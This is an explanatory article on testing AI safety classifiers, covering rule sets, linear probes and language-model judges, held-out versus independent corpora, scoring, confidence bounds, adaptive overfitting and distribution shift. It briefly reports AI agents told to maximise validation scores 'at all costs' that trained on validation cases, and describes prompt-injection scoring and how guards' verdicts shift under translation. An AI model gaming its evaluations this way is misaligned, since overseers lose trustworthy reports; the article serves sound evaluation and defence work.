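# Testing safety classifiers on data built independently of them

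## Safety classifiers, test sets and the scores used to compare them

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a prompt, a model's output or an agent's action is dangerous. Its measured accuracy can depend heavily on where the test cases came from. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) reported that one set of hand-written rules gave the right verdict on about 95% of cases in the author's own corpora but on 48% of cases in a separate corpus.

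AI developers run such classifiers as a separate layer around a chat model or an agent. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the question to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). AgentTrust sits between an agent and its tools. Before each command runs, it returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, review (a person must check the command) or block.

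### Rules, learned classifiers and language-model judges

A rule-based classifier consists of hand-written patterns and conditions. In Yang's first *AgentTrust* paper (May 2026), each rule pairs a regular expression (a pattern that matches stretches of text) with a risk level and a verdict. For example, a command containing "rm -rf /", which deletes everything on a machine, gets the verdict "block". The system has 170 such rules, and the most severe matching rule determines the verdict. If nothing looks suspicious, the action goes through.

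A rule set can also score a prompt by adding up points. The one in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) does this to detect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process. A prompt gets 1.2 points for telling the model to "act as" someone else and 3.6 for telling it to bypass its restrictions, so a prompt that does both scores 4.8.

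A learned classifier has parameters that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. Many are language models retrained to output "safe" or "unsafe", but the simplest is the linear probe. While a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the probe averages that sum over all n tokens and flags the text if

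σ( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b ) > τ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w the weights, b a constant, σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ the threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and three other models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets.

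A language-model judge is a general model given an instruction to classify text. Kramár's team at Google DeepMind append the text to a fixed detection prompt, send both to a Gemini model and parse the reply. The testing firm Artificial Analysis published its instruction in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The model must decide whether the user's content "should be blocked by a text safety guardrail" and return a label, safe or unsafe. Some products fall between a judge and a trained classifier, because their makers trained them for safety work but the operator supplies the policy as text.

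All three kinds can do the same job on the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), for example, compares a 174-rule version of AgentTrust's engine with four chat models that choose from the same four verdicts.

Tuning means any change to a classifier meant to improve its results. With rules, this means writing a new pattern or narrowing an old one. With a learned classifier, it means changing the examples and fitting the weights again. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic revised the written rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. With a judge, tuning means editing the prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts, saw no significant improvement and kept the one they had. This still counts as tuning because they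 chose the prompt by comparing results.

Any classifier that produces a score has an adjustable threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more safe ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a tradeoff, in which the classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. The company widened this margin for Fable 5 to miss fewer attacks, accepting that it would wrongly block more users.

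### Two ways to test on unseen cases

Suppose an AI assistant reads a company's email, and a classifier has to flag messages that contain planted instructions. The developers obtain 1,000 labelled emails from one company, set 200 aside at random, and use the other 800 to write rules, fit weights or try out prompts. The 800 are development data, meaning every case the developers looked at, including any they used only to set a threshold. The 200 are a held-out split, and a test on them is an in-distribution test because both sets came from the same process. Although the developers haven't seen these 200 emails, they have seen the company's signature block and its suppliers' names, and quite possibly other messages by the same attacker.

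If people with no access to the classifier or to the 800 emails collected 200 emails from another company, those 200 would be an independent corpus. Testing the classifier on them would be an out-of-distribution test, because a different process produced the cases while the task and the safety policy stayed the same. The difference between the two processes is called a distribution shift.

Both tests use 200 unseen emails, but one estimates the classifier's accuracy on more mail from the first company, and the other estimates its accuracy on mail from a company like the second. Neither result is its accuracy on email in general.

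The condition about policy matters because if the second company labels every request for a password reset as dangerous and the first does not, part of any drop in the score comes from their disagreement about labels. Independence depends on who made the cases and what they knew. If developers invent 200 strange emails themselves, the emails will not be an independent corpus, even though their distribution will be different.

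Akinrele and Gowda ran both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. They pooled 992 prompts from three public datasets and divided them into 694 for training, 149 for validation (choosing model versions and thresholds) and 149 for the in-distribution test. They then ran every detector, without changing the thresholds, on three collections of 768, 678 and 3,986 prompts from other sources.

### Scores from one table of results

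Say that 40 of the second company's 200 emails are dangerous, and the classifier does this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Safe | 8 | 152 | 160 |

This is a confusion matrix, and the usual scores come straight out of it.

| Score | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all cases | 188/200 = 94% |
| False-positive rate | safe cases flagged ÷ all safe cases | 8/160 = 5% |
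| False-negative rate | dangerous cases missed ÷ all dangerous cases | 4/40 = 10% |
| Recall | dangerous cases flagged ÷ all dangerous cases | 36/40 = 90% |
| Precision | dangerous cases flagged ÷ all flagged cases | 36/44 = 82% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.86 |

Accuracy is easy to misread. A classifier that never flags anything would be 80% accurate on these emails. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in models that predict whether an agent's next steps will be risky. Where most steps in the data were safe, the models missed a substantial share of the risky ones, yet their accuracy stayed fairly high.

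F1 fixes that fault but can give a high score to a classifier that flags everything. On a test where half the items are dangerous, flagging every item gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that pairs ethical with unethical plans, the small general model Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scored 0.667 in all five subject areas. It very likely flagged everything, yet it ranked far above three purpose-built safety models, which averaged between 0.18 and 0.26.

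F1 also depends on the share of dangerous cases, even when the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. About 7% of the prompts are toxic in one dataset that Artificial Analysis used, and 44% are unsafe in another. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of about 0.70 on the first and 0.92 on the second. So a fall in F1 from one corpus to another is weak evidence that the classifier did worse, unless the share of dangerous cases in each is known.

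The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas the confusion matrix above describes only one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The email test contains 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one dangerous and one safe case. If the classifier returned only yes or no, 36 × 152 = 5,472 pairs would be in the right order, 896 would tie and 32 would be in the wrong order, for an AUC of (5,472 + 896/2)/6,400 = 0.925.

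An operator who can accept flagging 1% of safe traffic needs a more specific measure than AUC, such as the recall at the threshold where the false-positive rate is 1%. This recall can be low even when the AUC is high. One detector that Akinrele and Gowda trained, based on the language model RoBERTa, had an AUC of 0.98 on the in-distribution test but caught 55% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm would have made the false-positive rate 2.5%, and the 1% limit therefore allowed none.

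A good AUC also doesn't guarantee that the threshold is in the right place. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes whose AUC held up on later versions of the same models, but a threshold set on one dataset failed to carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

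Graded verdicts also need a scoring convention. Yang defines accuracy as exact agreement with the label, which can be "allow", "warn", "review" or "block". A false positive is any verdict other than "allow" on a case labelled "allow", and a false negative is "allow" or "warn" on a case labelled "block". Sending a case labelled "block" to human review therefore lowers accuracy without counting as a false negative, so readers can't calculate accuracy from the two error rates alone.

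### What a test of a given size can show

A different 200 emails from the second company would have given a slightly different score. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: if people repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

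With p = 0.94 and n = 200, the interval runs from 90.7% to 97.3%. The false-negative rate is much less certain because it is based on only the 40 dangerous emails. The simple formula is also unreliable when there are few errors. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives a range of 4% to 23% for the false-negative rate.

When there are no errors, the simple formula wrongly gives a width of zero. The "rule of three" covers that case. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is almost 3. A classifier that missed none of the 40 dangerous emails could still have a miss rate of about 7.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 dangerous cases without a miss.

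The n in these formulas has to count separate cases. Yang reports that AgentTrust never blocked a harmless action outright in 45,000 actions. Those actions come from a simulation that replays verdicts already measured, and the paper's three corpora hold 1,119 cases in total, many of them dangerous. The bound is therefore much looser than the figure below 0.01% that 45,000 distinct, harmless actions would give.

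A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. It applies to more email from the same source, so a narrow interval around an in-distribution score doesn't show how well the classifier will do on another company's email. But it can rule out chance as the explanation for a gap between two scores. Yang's two figures differ by 47 percentage points, while their margins of error are about 2 points for the corpus of 630 cases and 7 points for the corpus of 189.

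### Rare dangers and false alarms

Test sets usually contain far more danger than real traffic does. Yang made about 55% of the 630-case corpus dangerous on purpose, to put the blocking rules under stress. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on that share, but precision does, and precision determines how many alarms are worth a person's time. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the relation, where π is the share of dangerous cases:

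precision = π × recall ÷ ( π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate )

A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, both respectable figures, has a precision of 98% on a test set that is 55% dangerous. In traffic where one case in 1,000 is dangerous, its precision is 4.5%. Of 100,000 such cases, 100 are dangerous and the classifier catches 95 of them, but it also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only 95 of its 2,093 flags are therefore correct, or about 21 false alarms for each real one.

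False alarms are common even in research settings. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe behaviour. These figures are shares of alarms, so they correspond to a precision of roughly 42% to 61%, although the paper describes them as a high false-positive rate.

If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier above would need a false-positive rate of about 0.095% for half of its alarms to be real. By the rule of three, showing that it had reached that rate would take about 3,150 safe test cases with no false alarms.

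## How tuning on test cases inflates the score

All the margins of error above assume that the developers finished the classifier before they saw its results on the test cases. Developers often run the test, read the mistakes, improve the classifier and run the test again. The second score tends to be too high, a problem researchers call adaptive overfitting. It happens even when the test cases and future cases come from the same source, so it is a separate problem from distribution shift. It can inflate scores on an independent corpus as easily as on a held-out split.

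### Why a repaired classifier needs new cases

A test score is an average over a sample. Suppose developers finish a classifier and then draw 600 cases at random from its traffic. The classifier is no more likely to be right on those 600 than on any other 600, so its accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the rest. This holds only if the sample is random and nobody has adjusted the classifier to it.

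Suppose a developer sees that the classifier got case 17 wrong and fixes the classifier so that it gets that case right. Nobody has done the same for the cases that will arrive next month, so the classifier is more likely to be right on case 17 than on a similar new case. The average over the 600 cases is therefore a little too high. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes predictors that people create with knowledge of earlier test results as "no longer independent of the test data".

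One repair can add at most 1/600 to the score, which hardly matters. After 90 repairs, though, most of the increase may come from cases that the developer fixed by hand. The higher score then confirms that the repairs work on the cases that prompted them, which the developer already knew. The repaired classifier may well be better, but the developer needs unseen cases to measure how much better. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, recommends keeping several test sets, so that after each round the developers can use the old one as a validation set.

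### Ninety misses, ninety rules

A rule-based classifier correctly classifies 510 of 600 test cases, or 85%. Its author reads the 90 misses, writes one rule for each and runs the test again, which raises the score to 100%.

The classifier's real improvement depends on how often the new rules apply outside the test set. Suppose each of the 90 rules corrects the verdict on 0.05% of fresh traffic, and no two rules correct the same case. Together they correct 90 × 0.05% = 4.5% of cases. If the true accuracy was 85% before, it is now 89.5%, a gain of 4.5 points compared with the 15 points measured on the test.

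The test overstates the improvement because each repaired case makes up 1/600 of the test, about 0.17%, which is more than three times its pattern's share of the traffic. Rare patterns that appear in a small sample are normally over-represented in this way. If the classifier's failures came from 300 patterns, each with a 0.05% share of the traffic, most of them wouldn't appear among the 600 cases, and more than 200 would still cause errors after the author had repaired the ones that did.

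New rules can also cause errors that don't show up in the test. A careful rule writer checks each rule against the 600 cases and narrows it until it causes no new errors on them. On fresh traffic, the rule may still flag harmless cases that the old version let through. If each of the 90 rules made 0.02% of fresh verdicts wrong, together they would reduce the real gain by 1.8 points, to 2.7.

The original 85% is still a valid estimate for the old rule set, with its usual confidence interval, but the 100% has no such interval. Authors who patch their rules can at least report it, as Yang did for AgentTrust's 630-case corpus. Yang added rules for missed cases, kept those cases in the test, and warned that the resulting 96.7% was not a zero-shot result.

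### Patterns that occur only once

The 0.05% figure was an assumption. For rules that match fixed signatures, the sample itself gives an estimate of how much they will miss.

Suppose an author sorts 300 attacks by pattern and finds 90 whose pattern no other attack in the set shares. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of new attacks with an unseen pattern is then 90/300, or 30%. If the author removes one attack at random, its pattern will be missing from the other 299 only if it is one of the 90, which has a 30% chance. The chance of an unseen pattern is almost the same for the next new attack from the same source.

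So an author who writes one rule per pattern catches all 300 attacks in the test but would still miss about 30% of new ones, even if they come from the same distribution. This assumes that each rule matches only its own pattern. A broader rule, such as one against sending any credentials file to an outside server, may catch patterns the author never saw, which would lower the true miss rate, but it will probably also raise more false alarms. The estimate also depends on how the author sorts attacks into patterns. An author who counts two commands as different patterns because they name different files will find more patterns that occur once, so the sorting should follow what the rules would match.

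By the same estimate, the gain in the 600-case example looks generous. All 90 misses in that example needed different rules. If each rule matches only its own pattern, about 90/600, or 15%, of fresh cases will still fail, the same share as before the repairs. The estimate has sampling error, and the true gain can't be exactly zero, but a gain of 4.5 points would require rules that generalize somewhat beyond the cases they were written to fix.

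### What the mathematics guarantees

Testing several classifiers on the same cases is safe if the developers fixed all of them in advance. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single classifier. The chance that its accuracy on n random cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k classifiers, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most the sum of the k separate chances. This second step is the union bound, and it gives 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the largest error to expect with 95% confidence:

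ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / (2n) )

With 600 cases, the error is at most 5.5 points for one classifier and at most 8.3 points for 90. The formula in the previous section gives only 2.9 points for one classifier with 85% accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger limit because it uses no approximation and allows for any true accuracy. Since k is inside a logarithm, extra classifiers raise the limit slowly, and even a million would raise it only to 12.1 points.

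In the patching example, the score was off by 10.5 points, more than the formula's maximum for 90 classifiers. The formula doesn't apply there because the author chose the rules after seeing the cases.

The union bound adds up chances over a list of classifiers that someone could have written before drawing the test cases. A developer who reacts to scores can't list just k classifiers in advance, because each new version depends on earlier scores. A score of 510 leads to one second version, and a score of 495 might lead to another. A test with 600 cases has 601 possible scores, so there may be 601 possible second versions and 601² possible third versions. The developer builds only one of each, but the sum has to include all of them because the test cases influence which one gets built.

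Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses only the scores. The attacker submits k sets of random guesses, keeps those that score better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On a test set of n cases, the inflation grows with √(k/n), compared with √((ln k)/n) for classifiers fixed in advance. With 600 submissions and 600 cases, the combined guesses would score about 71% on the test set but would still be right half the time on new cases.

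An author who reads the cases can do much more than this attacker. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) bounds the effect using the number of bits needed to describe the classifier. A classifier that takes b bits to describe is one of 2ᵇ candidates, so 2ᵇ replaces k in the formula, and the error in the score is at most about a constant times √(b/n). The description has to make sense to an expert who knows everything in the field up to the day the test set was created and nothing since. For the image classifier ResNet-152, the description needed as few as 426 bits if the expert already knew an earlier network. The measured error on the 50,000 test images was 4.5%, and the bound guaranteed that the true error was below 7.4%.

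If each of the 90 new rules takes only 10 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary text, the total is 900 bits. With 600 cases, the formula then gives a possible error of 72 points. This kind of mathematics therefore can't rule out a large error, though that doesn't mean the score is actually off by 72 points.

### Test sets that give away less

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that tuning on test cases can inflate the score even when the data is pure noise. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random features each, gave every case a random label, and split the cases into a training half and a holdout half. The labels were random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. Their simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same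 direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout half because the analyst had used that half to choose the features. One remedy is to release less information about the test cases.

Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout cases. The analyst may do anything with the training half. To check a classifier, the analyst submits it to the program, which compares the classifier's accuracy on the training and holdout halves. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, plus some random noise), the program returns the training figure, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise added. After it has returned a set number of holdout figures, it stops responding. On the random data, the reported accuracy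 stayed close to the true 50%.

The Ladder is a simpler method that publishes a new score only if the new classifier beats the previous best score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that score. The developer therefore learns very little from most attempts, and the number of possible next versions stays small enough for the union bound to apply again. The possible error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of attempts.

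Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its margin from the data. On the 600 cases, a rule that repaired one case and changed nothing else would raise the score by exactly the margin, so the Ladder would not report an improvement. Repairing two cases would be enough. But the Ladder and the reusable holdout were both meant for people who see only scores, and neither protects against an author who has read the missed cases and submits 90 repairs at once.

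Protection also weakens when the developer gets several scores per attempt. This is normal for safety classifiers, whose reports may include a miss rate for each type of attack and a false-positive rate. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied a Ladder-like rule that releases a classifier's separate scores unless an earlier classifier did at least as well on all of them. More attempts count as progress under this rule, so the developer receives more information. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the 90th-percentile gap between scores on reused and fresh cases over repeated trials averaged 8.4 points, compared with 4.1 when only record overall scores were released. The attacks took thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

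### Quieter ways to tune on the test

Developers can tune a safety classifier on test cases without writing a rule for any of them. Dwork and colleagues mention using test results to choose settings, select features, or decide when to stop training, as well as testing many versions but reporting only the best. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes choosing settings this way as common practice in machine learning.

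Choosing the threshold using the test cases can inflate a classifier's results. Suppose a test contains 40 harmless cases and the team sets the threshold just above the highest score among them. This guarantees a false-positive rate of zero on the test. But a new harmless case is as likely as any of the 40 to have the highest score of the 41, so it has a 1/41 chance, or about 2.4%, of raising a false alarm.

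When people tune a language-model judge on test cases, they usually do it by changing the prompt. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 85%, their scores on 600 cases will differ by chance, and the best would score about 87.7% if the prompts made their errors independently. Because the prompts run on the same model, they share most of their errors, so the inflation is smaller. Adding test cases the judge got wrong to the prompt as worked examples is more serious, and is close to what the rule author did.

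Teams may also revise the labels after a test. They naturally recheck the cases where the classifier disagreed with the label, and some of those labels will be wrong. Suppose the team reviews the 90 misses from the earlier example and overturns 18 labels. Accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. But nobody has reviewed the 510 agreements, and some of those labels are wrong too. If 15 are wrong, accuracy with fully corrected labels is 85.5%. Each correction was valid, but together they inflated the score because the team reviewed only cases where a change could raise it.

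Yang wrote four rules that match made-up domain names in the 300-case benchmark, such as evil.com. AgentTrust scored 97.0% on the benchmark with these rules and 95.0% without them. Yang kept the rules out of the product and reported the lower score as the headline result. Readers who saw only the 97.0% could not have known that these rules had raised it.

Tuning on the test set probably makes a comparison between different kinds of classifiers unfair, even if everyone does it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* suggests that some researchers may tune this way because they believe the comparison stays fair as long as everyone does the same. Suppose the rule author from the example competes against a judge with a true accuracy of 92%, whose developer picks the best of 20 prompts on the same 600 cases. The judge will score about 94% at most on those cases, and the patched rules will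 score 100%. On fresh cases from the same source, the judge gets 92% and the rules get 89.5%. The ranking reverses without any distribution shift, because reading the cases helped the rule author far more than it helped the judge's developer.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

The main objection to this argument is that people have reused test sets heavily for years and the damage seems small. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Each competition has a public test set, which produces the scores participants see while they work, and a private one, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions. If participants had overfitted to the public cases, their private scores should have been clearly lower.

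Repeated testing mostly did not inflate public scores in the competitions scored by accuracy. The most popular of these had about 35,000 submissions, and its public and private scores stayed close. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically worth less than one percentage point. Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, but four of these had very small test sets (one public set contained 90 cases) or data from only a few people. Outside competitions, a replication of the ImageNet image benchmark found little sign of this problem, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found no overfitting from the choice of settings in about 60% of the runs it analysed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) concludes that test reuse appears not to have been a problem in practice.

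This is good evidence about developers who see only an overall score on a large test set, but a rule author's situation is different. Kaggle participants received the test cases without labels and didn't know which ones were public, whereas a rule author reads each missed case next to its correct label. The participants also fitted their models to separate training data, so a change to a model usually moved many predictions at once. A rule can correct the result on one test case without changing the others. The three AgentTrust corpora are also small, with 1,119 cases in total. Based on their results, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

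In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts each. When the agents saw only their scores on the validation cases, those scores stayed close to the scores on a hidden holdout set. The researchers then gave agents the validation cases and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Often the agents had trained on the validation cases.

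Bertran and colleagues also had a second agent rebuild each model from a short description, without access to the validation cases. Under the first condition, 32-token descriptions were enough to match the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Under the second, even 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the inflated result at any of the 38 overfitted checkpoints. This fits Arora and Zhang's argument about bits, because a good training recipe takes fewer bits to describe than a list of individual test cases and their answers, or a list of 90 patches.

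The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of access to the cases, because the researchers also pushed the agents hard and, for several tasks, used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. A conscientious rule author would try to write rules that generalise, and would probably inflate the score less than those agents did. Still, the Kaggle result should not reassure that author much, because it depends on participants being unable to see and fix individual misses, as the author does. The result is more relevant to someone who adjusts one threshold or compares a few prompts by their total scores, if the test set is large.

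The Kaggle study is also limited because the public and private cases in almost all of the competitions were random parts of the same collection, so the comparison measured only the effect of test reuse. The largest gap came from a competition where the two parts were drawn differently. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test reuse.

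## Kinds of distribution shift, and how one can reverse a ranking

A distribution shift can change what the cases look like, how many of them are dangerous, or which of them count as dangerous. Some of these changes can reverse which of two classifiers performs better.

Write x for an input, such as an email or a command, and y for its label, safe or dangerous. Every source of cases has a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each combination of input and label. It factors in two ways:

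p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y∣x) = p(y) · p(x∣y)

p(x) is the probability of each input, and p(y∣x) is the probability that a given input is dangerous or safe. In the other factoring, p(y) is the share of dangerous and safe cases, and p(x∣y) is the distribution of inputs with each label. The table follows Michel's *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). It uses p for distributions in the source of the development data and q for those that differ in the new source.

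| Kind of shift | Development data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) · p(y∣x) | q(x) · p(y∣x) |
| Prior shift | p(y) · p(x∣y) | q(y) · p(x∣y) |
| Subpopulation shift | Σ αₖ pₖ(x, y) | Σ βₖ pₖ(x, y) |
| Concept shift | p(x) · p(y∣x) | p(x) · q(y∣x) |

### What can change between two sources

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, built an unusually clean example. They took 1,220 labelled steps by AI agents and translated only the user's request into five languages, leaving the agent's proposed action, its history and the label byte-identical. They also made a version that differed from the original only in spacing, to measure how often a trivial edit changes the verdict. Across nine classifiers with under 13 billion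 parameters, the share of verdicts that changed was 1.5 percentage points higher for French requests than for the spacing edit, and 4.4 points higher for Amharic requests. The length and context of inputs can also shift. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares verdicts on the same harmful query with and without retrieved documents.

Under prior shift, the share of dangerous cases changes, but dangerous and safe cases each look the same as before. For example, the earlier move from a test set that is 55% dangerous to traffic that is 0.1% dangerous changed precision but not recall or the false-positive rate.

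Prior shift also changes p(y∣x), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes, and this can change the best verdict on an ambiguous input. For example, the command "kubectl get secret" reads stored credentials from a computing cluster. Yang points out that an engineer fixing a fault and a thief stealing credentials may type exactly the same command. If the command is equally common among dangerous and safe cases, its chance of being dangerous equals the overall share of dangerous cases. For a classifier that sees only the text, the more accurate verdict is then "dangerous" in the test set, where most cases are dangerous, and "safe" in the traffic, where most are safe.

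Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of the groups in the data but not the distribution within each group. If the groups are threat types, a developer's corpus might consist mostly of commands that destroy files, while the attacks on a customer are mostly data theft. The weights αₖ and βₖ in the table are group k's shares of the two sources. Prior shift is the special case with two groups, safe and dangerous.

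Concept shift means that the same input gets a different label. In Michel's example from toxicity detection, some slurs are insults when outsiders use them but acceptable within the community that has reclaimed them. The right label therefore depends on the speaker, and the classifier may have no information about who that is.

A change in what the labels mean has a similar effect. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked two popular datasets that pair a "chosen" response with a "rejected" one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means only the safer of the two, and a language-model judge found 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" means less helpful, and the judge found 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. A team that read "chosen" as "safe" and "rejected" as "dangerous" would be scoring its classifier against a different policy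 in each dataset, and neither policy would be the team's own.

New data may also contain inputs that could not have occurred in the old source. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. If every request in the development data is in English, an Amharic request lies outside the support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift fails for such inputs. The old source has no labels for them, so any assumption about how it would have labelled them fits the data equally well. A written safety policy can determine the correct labels if it covers requests in every language.

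Real shifts usually combine several of these changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a monitor could detect a shift from a classifier's scores alone. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones from a different collection, such as paraphrases or jailbreaks. Wording and the share of harmful prompts therefore changed together, and Leong warns that an alarm may reflect either. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that nobody can tell prior shift from covariate shift using unlabelled data alone. With labels, a tester can check recall and the false-positive rate separately. If both hold steady while accuracy changes, the cause is probably prior shift.

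### Harder cases, different tasks and attackers who adapt

A classifier can score low on difficult cases even when the data hasn't shifted. Suppose testers keep only the 50 hardest of the 200 held-out emails from the first company. The score will fall, although every email came from the same mailbox as the development data. The result shows how the classifier handles that company's hard emails, but it is little evidence of how it would handle another company's.

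*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for separating the causes of a drop in performance. The method trains an extra classifier to predict which source each case came from, and treats cases it can't confidently assign as common to both sources. It then divides the drop among three causes: a larger share of hard but familiar cases, a changed relation between inputs and labels, and cases that were rare or absent in the old source. The paper's running example is a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Reweighting the West Virginia data may help if Maryland has more people from groups that were already hard to predict, but someone has to collect new data if Maryland has groups that West Virginia lacks.

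A big enough change in the distribution amounts to a different task. Michel gives the extreme case of reversing every label, which changes only the distribution but makes the two tasks opposites. A less extreme case is testing a detector of planted instructions on hate speech. A bad score there is not an out-of-distribution failure, because the detector was not built to catch hate speech.

An attacker who adapts to the classifier is a separate problem. An attacker who can see what gets through will change the cases in response, so each classifier faces its own distribution q, usually one that is bad for it. A fixed corpus can't measure this effect because its cases are the same for every classifier. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, no attacker adapted to the classifiers, yet the rules missed 52.9% of the cases they should have blocked in the separate corpus. Shift alone caused those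 misses, and a determined attacker could presumably cause more.

### What theory guarantees about the error

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It limits a classifier's error on a new source T, the target, using its error on the old source S:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is a classifier from some family, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source S and the target T. The distance d(S, T) depends on the family, and ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier in the family can reach. In words, the target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between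 the two distributions, plus the best joint error. When d is estimated from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that reaches the best joint error.

1. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So the error of h is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. Their rate of disagreement on T is at most ½d higher than on S.
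3. On S, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, since the two error rates of h* sum to λ. Unfamiliar inputs tend to increase d. Concept shift increases λ, because no classifier can do well for two companies that label the same emails in opposite ways.

The bound applies to each classifier separately and also holds with source and target swapped, so each classifier's target error lies within ½d + λ of its source error. Suppose the rules have a source error of 5%, the judge has 10%, and ½d + λ is 20 points. The rules' target error can then be anything from 0% to 25%, and the judge's anything from 0% to 30%, so either could be the better classifier on the new source. The bound guarantees the old order only if ½d + λ is below 2.5 points, half the gap between the two source errors.

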